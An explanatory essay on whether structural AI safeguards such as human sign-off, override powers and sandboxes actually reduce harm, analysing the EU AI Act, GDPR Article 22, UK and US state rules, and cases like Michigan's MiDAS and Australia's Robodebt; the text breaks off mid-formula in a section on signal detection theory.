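# AI rules that rely on system structures, and whether those structures constrain the system

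## What it takes for a safeguard to constrain an AI system

Laws, technical standards and company policies on artificial intelligence often name structural safeguards, which are parts or arrangements of a system meant to protect against harm. Examples include a person who approves each decision, a second model that checks the first, a network with no outside connection, a stop button, and a limit on who may use a model. For example, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires people to oversee high-risk systems, the most heavily regulated class that the Act permits. The Act divides most of its duties between the provider, broadly the organisation that develops a system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

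A structural safeguard constrains an AI system if it makes a harmful outcome measurably less likely or less severe than it would be without the safeguard. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same test to human oversight, judging its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Even a safeguard in daily use fails this test if harm would be just as likely and as severe without it.

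### The signature in the benefits office

Suppose an AI system at a benefits office reads applications and recommends refusing some of them. An official must sign each refusal. The signature is a human review step, a point at which a person must look at an AI output before it takes effect. Each month the system recommends 1,000 refusals, and 100 of those applicants are entitled to the money.

An office manual may require an official to sign each decision, while the software sends the letters overnight without waiting for a signature. In Michigan, there was a dispute over whether people were actually reviewing automated decisions. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and impose penalties. The state said that a person had reviewed every automatic fraud flag since then. Michigan Public (2016), a broadcaster,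 reported that many people involved in the process doubted this, and John Philo of the Sugar Law Center said that the state was still deciding fraud cases automatically.

Now suppose the official does open and sign all 1,000 files. The office has records showing that the step happened, but all 100 wrong refusals still go out. The official's catch rate, the share of wrong or dangerous outputs that a check stops, is zero. So is the override rate, the share of all AI outputs, right or wrong, that reviewers reject or change. Officials with the same override rate can have different catch rates. An official who rejects 50 recommendations at random will, on average, stop five wrong refusals and 45 correct recommendations, for an override rate of 5% and a catch rate of 5%. A colleague who correctly rejects 50 has the same override rate but a catch rate of 50%. If the office counts only overrides,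 it cannot tell the two officials apart. It could do so with a seeded test, in which a manager places 20 refusals known to be wrong among the month's ordinary files and counts how many each official stops.

Officials may sign everything because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Working conditions can have the same effect. de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, examined Avola, a tool that applies welfare law as coded rules to advise caseworkers in a Dutch city. According to the city's public register of algorithms, the caseworker has the final say. A legal adviser from a civil society group pointed out that the register could not show the conditions under which caseworkers decide. They might be short of time, and they might have to justify any departure from the recommendation in a report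 for quality-assurance staff to check, which would make disagreeing more work than agreeing. The study had eight participants and did not measure how often caseworkers catch errors, so it shows how sign-off could fail, but not that it does. Many governments rely on the same arrangement. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies of this type.

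Michigan does have numbers, though they need careful reading. The agency rechecked 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed, with results that appear in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The computer alone had resolved 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85%. The computer had opened the other 22,589 and passed them to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44% of those. It is tempting to credit the investigators with the difference. But the cases that went to investigators may have been stronger or weaker from the start, and the review covered only findings that ended in a penalty, so any case that an investigator threw out is missing. No catch rate can come from these figures. They do show that roughly 9,900 findings went through an investigator's hands and still did not survive a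 second look. (In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, people had received money they were not entitled to, but had not meant to defraud anyone.)

### Three ways to write the rule

A regulator who wants the office to do better can choose among three kinds of rule, which *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts by the stage of an organisation's work at which they intervene. A design rule, which the paper calls technology-based, prescribes equipment or steps, for example that an official must sign every refusal. A performance rule sets a result, for example that no more than one refusal in 200 may be wrong, and leaves the means open. A management rule prescribes planning. Under such a rule, the office would have to work out how its system could refuse people wrongly, choose countermeasures, monitor them and correct what fails.

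Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice of rule depends on how much it costs the government to measure results, and on how similar the regulated organisations are, both to one another and over time. Performance rules suit cases where results are cheap to measure, and design rules suit similar organisations with stable technology. They see the strongest case for management rules where results are hard to measure and organisations differ. Their examples include meat processing, where inspectors cannot see or smell microbes and plants vary widely. Since 1996 US regulators have required each meat and poultry processor to find the points in its own process where it can control contamination, set a limit at each, and keep records.

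Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, put AI in this group. They argue that AI has too many uses, which change too fast, for a fixed list of designs, and that a simple prohibition can fail because a model that may not use race as a variable can still discriminate through zip codes. They count the risk-management duty in Article 9 of the AI Act as a management rule. They also allow for narrow prescriptions, such as giving an AI-assisted brake the same test as any other brake, or requiring a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when a user asks how to self-harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) views the Act less favourably, as a set of rigid process requirements, and warns that a requirement suited to credit scoring in a bank may be wrong for content moderation on a platform. The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because the Act mixes types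 of rule. Coglianese and Crum class its bans on certain practices and its standards for training data as guardrails.

Management rules can fail because an organisation can plan and then do nothing. Coglianese and Lazer model the choice in two stages. A firm pays a cost C to plan. It expects a payoff E(M) from carrying out the plan, but learns the true payoff M only after planning. Without penalties, it plans if E(M) is greater than C, and acts if M is greater than zero. Sometimes planning looks like a waste of money but reveals measures that pay for themselves, and then the regulator need only enforce the planning. Massachusetts takes this approach with toxic chemicals. Its law requires firms to write plans for using less, but not to follow them, and in one survey about 80% of facilities had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. If M is negative, a firm whose regulator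 checks only its plan will not carry it out. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is also the hardest, where firms lack sufficient reason either to plan or to act.

Enforcing action alone can backfire too. In one example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a benefit of $1 million, so E(M) is $100,000. If there is also a 10% chance that the plan will reveal something the regulator then forces the firm to do at a cost of $2 million, E(M) falls to minus $100,000, and the firm is better off not planning.

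A completed plan may contain very little. De Troya and colleagues read the fundamental-rights assessment that the city of Avola had filled in. In answer to a question about error metrics, the city wrote that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

A performance rule would force someone to produce the error rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes AI standards of this type, built on a publicly agreed limit on failure comparable to aviation's 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. No major jurisdiction has set such a limit for AI, and current AI standards deal almost exclusively with process. Error rates are also hard to measure. The benefits office would have to establish what each refused applicant, or a good sample of them, was really owed. Michigan found out how inaccurate its fraud findings were only by reopening tens of thousands of files.

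Design rules have an advantage here because the office knows exactly what it must do, an inspector can check a stack of files for signatures in minutes, and nobody has to agree on a tolerable error rate first. A design rule can also apply from the first day, before there are any results to measure, which matters most for harms that are rare and severe. The US Clean Air Act lets regulators prescribe a working practice instead of an emission limit where measuring emissions is not feasible. Such practices must meet the Act's requirements, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down standards for brick and ceramics kilns partly because they did not.

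But the inspector learns only that the 1,000 signatures exist. A design rule protects people only to the extent that the structure it names constrains the system, and someone has to examine the structure to find out whether it does.

### Five questions to ask of a safeguard

The five questions below help assess whether a safeguard constrains an AI system. They can identify where a safeguard could let harm through, even if nobody has tested it yet. They do not come from a statute or standard, and they cannot replace measurement.

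1. Does every route to the harm pass through the safeguard?
2. Can the safeguard recognise the harmful case?
3. Can it stop that case in time?
4. Does it fail independently of what it checks?
5. Does it still hold when the system becomes more capable?

In the benefits office, the harm is that someone entitled to money doesn't get it. A signed refusal can cause this, but the system might also mark an application as incomplete and leave it in a queue, or award too little, and nobody signs off on either. Michigan's gap in review was far wider, since most of the findings it rechecked had never reached an investigator. To meet this requirement, the office would have to list the ways an applicant can end up without money they are owed and add a review step for each.

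Whether an official recognizes a wrong recommendation depends on what information the official can see. A member of the ombudsman's staff in the Avola study raised the possibility that records could be out of date. If an applicant lost her job in March and the database still shows her wages, a caseworker who has only the database and the recommendation will see nothing wrong. Calling the applicant might reveal the error. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim account of cases with some staff involvement, attributes 15% of the reversals to new information the agency obtained by contacting the claimant.

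The signature does fairly well on timing because it comes before the refusal takes effect. But the official still needs time to read the file and the authority to say no. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it. Other settings leave much less time to intervene. In the fatal 2018 crash of a self-driving car in Arizona, which Coglianese and Crum recount, the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and the human driver who was supposed to take over was reportedly watching television on her phone. Correcting harm afterward, when it happens at all, is a poor substitute for preventing it. Dedyaev (2026) reports in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* that switching MiDAS on took a single administrative decision, while undoing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement.

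How many errors a second check catches depends partly on whether its failures are independent of the first's, meaning that they coincide no more often than chance predicts. Suppose the office's system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 refusals, and the official, working from separate evidence, misjudges one file in five. If their mistakes coincide only by chance, both are wrong on 20 files (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2), and review cuts the wrong refusals from 100 to 20. If the official works from the same faulty record as the system, their mistakes fall on the same files and all 100 can survive. Michigan's interim figures look much more like the second case. The agency had reversed 6,872 of the 14,454 staff-involved findings it had reviewed by then, and 72% of those reversals were needed because it had spread a person's wages evenly over a whole quarter, which made it look as though people had worked in weeks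 when they claimed benefits. An investigator who applies that method to the same wage data will confirm the computer's mistake.

A signature is more likely to fail the question about capability than any of the others. Suppose the office buys a better system, which makes only ten wrong refusals in 1,000 and writes fluent reasons for every one. Applicants benefit, but the official must now read a hundred files on average to encounter one error, and that error comes with a persuasive explanation. A catch rate measured on the old system can't be used to predict the rate on the new one. If managers respond to the better accuracy by sending each official five times as many files, the signature may add almost no protection.

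The office might later buy an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as running commands or sending messages. An agent with access to the payment system could stop someone's money without producing a refusal for the official to sign, so the office would need other safeguards. It could use approval prompts, which ask the agent's user to permit one particular action, or a classifier, a model that sorts inputs, outputs or actions into allowed and blocked. It could run the agent in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. Or the agent's provider could place it in a deployment tier, a category of model or user to which particular safeguards or access limits apply, and open that tier only to some offices. The five questions apply to each of these safeguards as they do to the signature, but the answers differ.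 A sandbox with no connection to the payment system can prevent the agent from stopping a payment and doesn't have to detect that the action is wrong, whereas an approval prompt returns the decision to a person who may be in a hurry.

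## How human involvement and split systems change a system's legal class

The signature in the benefits office can also affect which rules apply to a decision, whether or not it helps catch errors. Under several laws, the rules depend on whether a person took part in the decision, so an office that adds a signature may be meeting one duty or avoiding another. A provider can similarly affect which rules apply by splitting one system into several smaller ones, each of which appears too limited for the strictest rules.

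Human review that is only a formality does more harm when it exempts a decision from a law than when the law requires it. When an official signs without reading, the applicant loses one of several protections if the law required the review, but loses all the protections the law would have given her if the review exempts the decision.

### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. An organisation can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly agrees. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention,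 give their view and contest the decision.

All of this hangs on the word "solely". If an official really considers each refusal, Article 22 does not apply to the benefits office at all. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think it likely that the vast majority of AI systems in use fall outside the Article, and they worry about how little anyone will then learn about those systems. (They count the right of access among the losses, which goes too far. People can still ask what data an organisation holds on them. What they may lose is an explanation of the logic behind the decision.)

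European data protection authorities stated in guidance from 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and supplies them to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weightings secret, and argued that its customers made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would be left without an explanation, because only the agency can explain the score and it would not count as making the decision.

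The Court looked at what people did with the output, and their presence alone did not settle the matter. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal, so the override rate was near zero. The judgment sets no threshold. A lender that turns down 99 of every 100 low-scoring applicants draws strongly on the score, but it is unclear whether one that turns down 70 does.

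### "Meaningful" involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new Articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, as the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. She describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive scheme that relies on safeguards. The Data Protection Act's rules for police and other law-enforcement bodies, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), contain the same test and came fully into force on the same day.

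Under Article 22C, an organisation that takes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These duties do not apply if someone was meaningfully involved from the start, so human involvement before the decision removes the right to demand it afterwards. That is reasonable if the first reviewer examined the case, but if the reviewer just clicked through it, the applicant loses the chance to argue her case to a person and gets no real review in return.

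On paper, the word "meaningful" rules out a token signature, but someone has to decide what counts as meaningful. Article 22D lets a government minister do this through regulations declaring that a described type of case does or does not involve meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to exclude weak review steps, or to approve a type of step whose catch rate nobody has measured. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has added material on this question to its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

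The ICO looked at how more than 30 employers use automated tools in recruitment and found that employers often rely solely on the tools, without effective human oversight, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement". Neither finding includes the rate at which human reviewers catch errors, but an employer with no effective review cannot credibly claim to be outside Article 22A, whatever it promises in its privacy notice.

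In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of both Houses of Parliament, called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It concluded that merely having a "human in the loop" does not amount to meaningful involvement. According to Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026), the committee wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need the time and power to act on that view. The committee's recommendations have not changed anything yet. The government's deadline to reply has passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

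Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for claims of human oversight that have little substance. Such claims use phrases like "human in the loop" to show a system in the best possible light. They trace the loop to remotely operated machines, where sensors send information to a person, who sends instructions back. A decision system usually has no such return path, so an applicant can't tell from the phrase what the official can see or change. They suggest asking what effect the human has and whether any work demonstrates it.

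The critique is an argument about language and includes no new measurements, but the law can give companies a motive for the behaviour it describes. Wilson and colleagues point to the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which has since been withdrawn. The directive would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, and so would have rewarded companies for mentioning a human without giving details.

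### The exemption in the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a human reviewer can affect a system's classification only at the second stage. At the first stage, a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's assessment. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is one of the uses listed in Annex III, which spans eight areas, including hiring, public benefits, policing and border control. For Annex III uses, only the purpose counts, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. Adding a reviewer does not change a system's purpose. The benefits office's software evaluates people's eligibility for public assistance, so it belongs on the list whether or not a reviewer signs off.

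At the second stage, Article 6(3) lets the provider of a listed system exempt it from the high-risk class. The system has to meet at least one of four conditions, which the Commission illustrates with examples:

- It performs a narrow procedural task. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for qualifies, and so does flagging incomplete forms. Labelling documents as "useful" or "less useful" does not, because that is a judgement about the evidence.
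- It improves the result of human work that is already complete, for instance by flagging contradictions in a finished decision. A tool that proposes a substantially different result fails.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a finished human assessment "without proper human review". An office could use such a tool to compare completed eligibility checks with earlier ones.
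- It performs a preparatory task. Finding the legal provisions that a caseworker will need qualifies. Recommending an outcome for the case does not.

All four conditions rest on the idea that such a system does not materially influence the outcome of the decision. But nobody has to measure that influence, and once a system meets a condition, there is no separate assessment of whether it poses a significant risk. The European Commission accepts that some risks may remain and responds by reading the conditions narrowly.

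A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, economic situation or reliability. Predicting who will do well in a job is profiling, but sorting people by age or height need not be. The rule can also apply when the people profiled are staff. In one of the Commission's examples, software that checks recruitment decisions for inconsistency loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

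The provider decides whether its own system qualifies. Before selling the system or putting it into service, the provider must write down the intended purpose, why the system falls within Annex III, which condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. It must also register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the assessment at any time, reclassify the system, order corrections, and penalise a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

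How much people do, and when, can help to show that the software's task is procedural or preparatory, or that the software only improves finished work. The European Commission adds that a provider cannot qualify for the exemption simply by requiring human involvement. But the legal text itself includes human review in the condition on decision patterns. The draft sets a high bar for this review, because the reviewer must re-examine the material behind the original assessment as well as the software's result.

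The high-risk duties, including human oversight under Article 14, do not apply to an exempt system. A provider can cite the caseworker's role as evidence that its software is merely preparatory. If that argument succeeds, the rule that would have equipped the caseworker to oversee the software no longer applies.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by the vendor Secure Privacy. No final version appears to have come out by early December.

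The duties will also start later than planned, on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for systems listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Council of the EU gave the change its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). One reason was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

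### A CV-screening pipeline in five modules

Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications for a job and buys a screening product with five modules. A recruiter reads the 50 applications that the product ranks highest and chooses whom to interview. She can open any of the other 950. The table shows how the Commission's draft applies to each module, first as a separate product and then as part of the pipeline.

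| Module | What it does | As a separate product | In this pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | Turns each CV into database fields | Can be exempt | High-risk, because it feeds the matcher |
| Licence checker | Looks up professional licences in an official register | Can be exempt | Depends on what follows a failed check |
| Matcher | Scores each applicant against the job description | High-risk | High-risk |
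| Sorter | Ranks applicants and shows the first 50 | High-risk | High-risk |
| Scheduler | Books interviews | Can be exempt | Can stay exempt |

The matcher is clearly high-risk. It predicts how well a person suits a job, which is profiling, so no exemption is available, even though the recruiter can overrule it. The European Commission gives a nearly identical example, in which recruiters may review and override the rankings. It classes that tool as high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision.

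The vendor might therefore replace the matcher with smaller pieces. One lists the skills in each CV, another counts how many of them appear in the job description, and the sorter ranks the applications by that count. Each step looks clerical, and the vendor could give each piece its own product page and self-assessment. The split would make no legal difference under the draft, because several AI systems that together materially influence a decision about a person count as one system. An exemption for a single module lapses if the whole system influences key aspects of the decision. The same applies to AI agents that act in a chain towards a high-risk purpose.

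The Commission wants to stop providers from avoiding the rules through system design, but its approach also has a practical justification. Suppose the parser misreads a two-column CV and drops five years of experience. The applicant gets a low score and ranks 400th, so nobody opens her file. She misses out on an interview because of an error in a component that only reformats text. The same mistake would matter less if recruiters read every application and used the parsed fields as an index.

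A part can keep its exemption if it is "genuinely separable" and does not feed outputs that materially influence how someone examines an individual case. The scheduler clearly qualifies, because it runs after the recruiter has chosen and sends nothing back. Whether the licence checker qualifies is less certain. In the version the European Commission treats as exempt, the checker returns only "confirmed" or "not confirmed", and staff follow up any problem by hand. If this company's pipeline automatically rejected every unconfirmed applicant, the checker would be deciding cases and would be unlikely to keep its exemption.

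Search tools are harder to classify. The draft exempts software that organises CVs into a searchable database for recruiters, because it treats this as a narrow procedural task (though it cites the lettered point for preparatory tasks, apparently by mistake). It classes a tool as high-risk if it takes a recruiter's criteria, finds matching profiles and generates a shortlist. But many search tools rank their results, so a recruiter who searches for "Java, five years" and reads only the first page is using something very like a shortlist, even if the vendor doesn't call it one.

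The company could take the product out of the high-risk class by removing the matcher and the sorter and having recruiters read all 1,000 applications. At five minutes each, that would take about 83 hours, compared with just over four hours for the 50 they read now. Most of the product's value to the company comes from leaving the other 950 unread, which also creates most of the risk to applicants.

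### The same pipeline in California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator defines human involvement more fully than the GDPR does. Its rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. Technology meets this test if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

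By that definition, the screening company has no human involvement in the 950 rejections, because nobody analysed anything about those applicants. There might be human involvement in the other 50 decisions if the recruiter reads the CVs as well as the scores. If recruiters properly reviewed all 1,000 files, the company could keep its matcher and still be outside California's rules, but the matcher would remain high-risk under the AI Act. California accepts good human review in place of its other protections, while the AI Act requires human oversight in addition to its other protections, which is safer if reviewers miss a lot.

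Colorado's legislature chose a test of influence when it passed its AI Act in 2024. The law covered AI that makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in one, meaning that its output assists the decision and is capable of altering the outcome. The matcher would meet that test even with a recruiter reading every file. The 2024 text also left out narrow procedural tasks and the detection of decision patterns, in words close to those of Article 6(3). Legislators have reopened the law since, at first to postpone it, so the 2024 wording may not be what binds companies now. (New York City's hiring-audit law also depends on how much weight an employer gives to a tool's output.)

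### Relying on the provider's declared purpose

One weakness of the AI Act's approach is that a company that wants lighter duties writes much of the evidence used to classify its system. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

A European Commission draft tries to limit this. It treats high-risk uses as part of a product's purpose if the provider presents the product as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. Forbidding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing or examples promote them. A customer that puts an ordinary tool to a high-risk use can take on the provider's duties.

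That last rule will be difficult to apply when nobody sells the whole pipeline. Suppose the company buys its parser from one firm and its skills list from another, and uses an office assistant built on a general-purpose model to rank the results. Each vendor may have described its product honestly, but the combined system ranks job applicants, so the company that assembled it may have become the provider of a high-risk system without realizing it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility passes along the supply chain.

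The draft also does not say how to measure "materially influence", "key aspects" or "genuinely separable". A provider could test influence by running the same 1,000 applications with a module switched on and then off, and counting how many of the top 50 names change. If 30 do, the module is not a clerical aid. But the four items required in the self-assessment are all descriptions, which a provider can write without running the software.

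The database also leaves out some systems that may be misclassified. Providers register a system there when they accept that its purpose is on the list but claim one of the four conditions. A provider that describes the purpose so that it matches no listed use doesn't need an exemption, so it doesn't have to write this assessment or register the system. An authority looking for misclassified systems would have to find that one some other way.

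## What a human reviewer must be able to do

Once a provider accepts that its system is high-risk, Article 14 of the AI Act requires it to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The July 2026 amendments postponed these duties, but the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page keeps the original wording.

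Article 14(4) concerns the person who does the overseeing. The provider must supply the system in such a way that this person is "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system recommends decisions to people;
- interpret the output correctly;
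- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

(A fifth item covers stop buttons, and a separate paragraph requires two people to confirm some biometric matches.)

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Where it controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed could present a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also tell people when a listed high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

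Neither article places a duty on the overseer or sets a share of errors that oversight must catch. At the benefits office, the software company could supply a reject button and a training course, and the office could appoint a qualified official with authority to use the button. She might still stop none of the wrong refusals. Being "aware" of automation bias may not help her much. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system.

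Whether such an arrangement would be lawful depends on what "effectively" means. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reads it as a minimum threshold, so measures that cannot reduce risk would fall short even if they covered every item on the list. But the Act does not say where the threshold lies. Technical standards will give companies that follow them a presumption of compliance, but courts will still have to judge disputed cases. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) says that checklists are simple but may not work, and that testing real overseers in many settings is expensive.

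### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, who come from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and work out what a person needs to achieve that. They conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

The reviewer needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An override that the organisation ignores does not count. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, gives an example from Poland in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers had the formal authority to change a category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited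 changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

The second condition is epistemic access. The overseer has to know roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what would happen if she intervened. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) mentions understanding the output but not the input. That omission matters when the input comes from records that may be out of date, as in the benefits office.

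Self-control means the reviewer can choose a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion or boredom can take this ability away. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight fails no matter how conscientious the reviewer is.

Finally, she needs fitting intentions, meaning she must want to reduce the risk. An HR manager who must both find the best candidates and check the hiring software for unfairness may have reasons not to check thoroughly. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, the government matched welfare recipients' reported income against tax data and sent debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, under internal targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

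The AI Act covers the first three conditions reasonably well. The power to override corresponds to causal power and self-control, and the items on understanding and interpretation correspond to epistemic access. The Act has little that corresponds directly to intentions, because the law regulates what people do, not why. An authority might argue that a Robodebt-style target denies reviewers the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires, but the text does not mention targets or caseloads.

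The four conditions come from conceptual analysis, not from measurements of how many errors reviewers catch. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough. The conditions are most useful for deciding where to look for the cause when an official stops no errors. An office that meets all four to some degree still doesn't know how many wrong refusals it sends out.

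### Required links and people who can correct

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two roles for a human reviewer. The reviewer is a gate if the process cannot produce a decision without them, as when an official must sign each letter before it goes out. The reviewer is a switch if the process runs by default but they can change or prevent its result, as when a supervisor can recall letters that would otherwise go out automatically. The paper uses this distinction to define "human in the loop" as a gate and "human on the loop" as a switch. A system that acts unless someone vetoes it within a minute therefore has a human on the loop.

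Baum and Laux argue that an overseer always acts as a switch, meaning someone who is prepared and able to intervene. A person who must click "approve" on every file is a gate. She is part of the process, but clicking does not make her an overseer. On their reading, the GDPR's rule on "solely" automated decisions seems to require a gate, which a rubber stamp can satisfy, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires a switch. An overseer who can intervene effectively may therefore protect people better than a required approver who does the job poorly.

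The two also fail differently. No refusals go out if the official at a gate falls ill, whereas they all go out if the supervisor at a switch falls asleep. But a gate spreads a person's attention evenly over every file, including the hundreds that need none, while a supervisor can spend an hour on the ten that look odd. The timing of a correction matters too, since a manager who reviews last week's decisions can improve next week's but can't stop the letters that have already gone out.

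In practice the same person often has both jobs. The benefits official has to keep processing files and also question the software that produces them. Baum and Laux accept that this may be unavoidable and suggest two remedies: a separate overseer who looks at patterns across many decisions, and software that shows the official where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

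A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake. She can approve a wrong output, or she can overturn a correct one. Let e be the share of the AI system's outputs that are wrong, d the reviewer's catch rate, and f the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. If each wrong output that she catches is put right, the share of wrong decisions after review is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors she adds. Suppose 500 of 10,000 recommended refusals are wrong, so that e is 5%. A reviewer who catches half of the errors and overturns 2% of the correct refusals leaves 250 wrong refusals in place and adds 190 wrong approvals. The final error rate is 4.4%, a modest improvement that requires reading 10,000 files. A second reviewer who catches 13.6% of the errors and overturns only 1% of the correct refusals misses 432 errors and adds 95.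 His final error rate is about 5.3%, which is worse than the 5% rate with no reviewer.

Review reduces the number of errors only if d, the share of wrong outputs the reviewer catches, is greater than f(1 − e)/e, where f is the share of correct outputs the reviewer overturns and e is the share of outputs that are wrong. By this measure, review becomes harder to justify as the software becomes more accurate. When 5% of outputs are wrong, the catch rate must be more than 19 times the rate of wrongful overturning. When 1% are wrong, it must be more than 99 times as high, so a reviewer who overturns one correct output in 99 must catch every error just to break even.

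The formula counts all errors equally, but some are often more harmful than others. Wrongly refusing a claim may leave the claimant unable to pay rent, while wrongly approving one costs the state the amount of that claim. An office might reasonably accept a higher total error rate in exchange for fewer wrong refusals. But it would have to decide how many wrong approvals it will tolerate for each wrong refusal it prevents, and Article 14 does not require anyone to do that.

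### Why reviewers let errors through

A reviewer may have a low catch rate because she cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones, or because she can but demands a lot of evidence before she overturns anything. Signal detection theory, a standard model of how people and machines tell signal from noise, distinguishes between these explanations. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying it to human oversight, with the AI system's errors as the signal.

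In the simplest version, each file looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Her impressions of correct files form a bell curve, and her impressions of wrong files form another of the same width, shifted towards suspicion. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is her sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime". It is a different quantity from d, the catch rate. If d′ is zero, she cannot distinguish wrong files from correct ones at all. She overturns every file that looks more suspicious than some threshold, called the criterion c, which the model measures from the midpoint between the two centres. Then

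catch rate: d = Φ(d′/2 − c)

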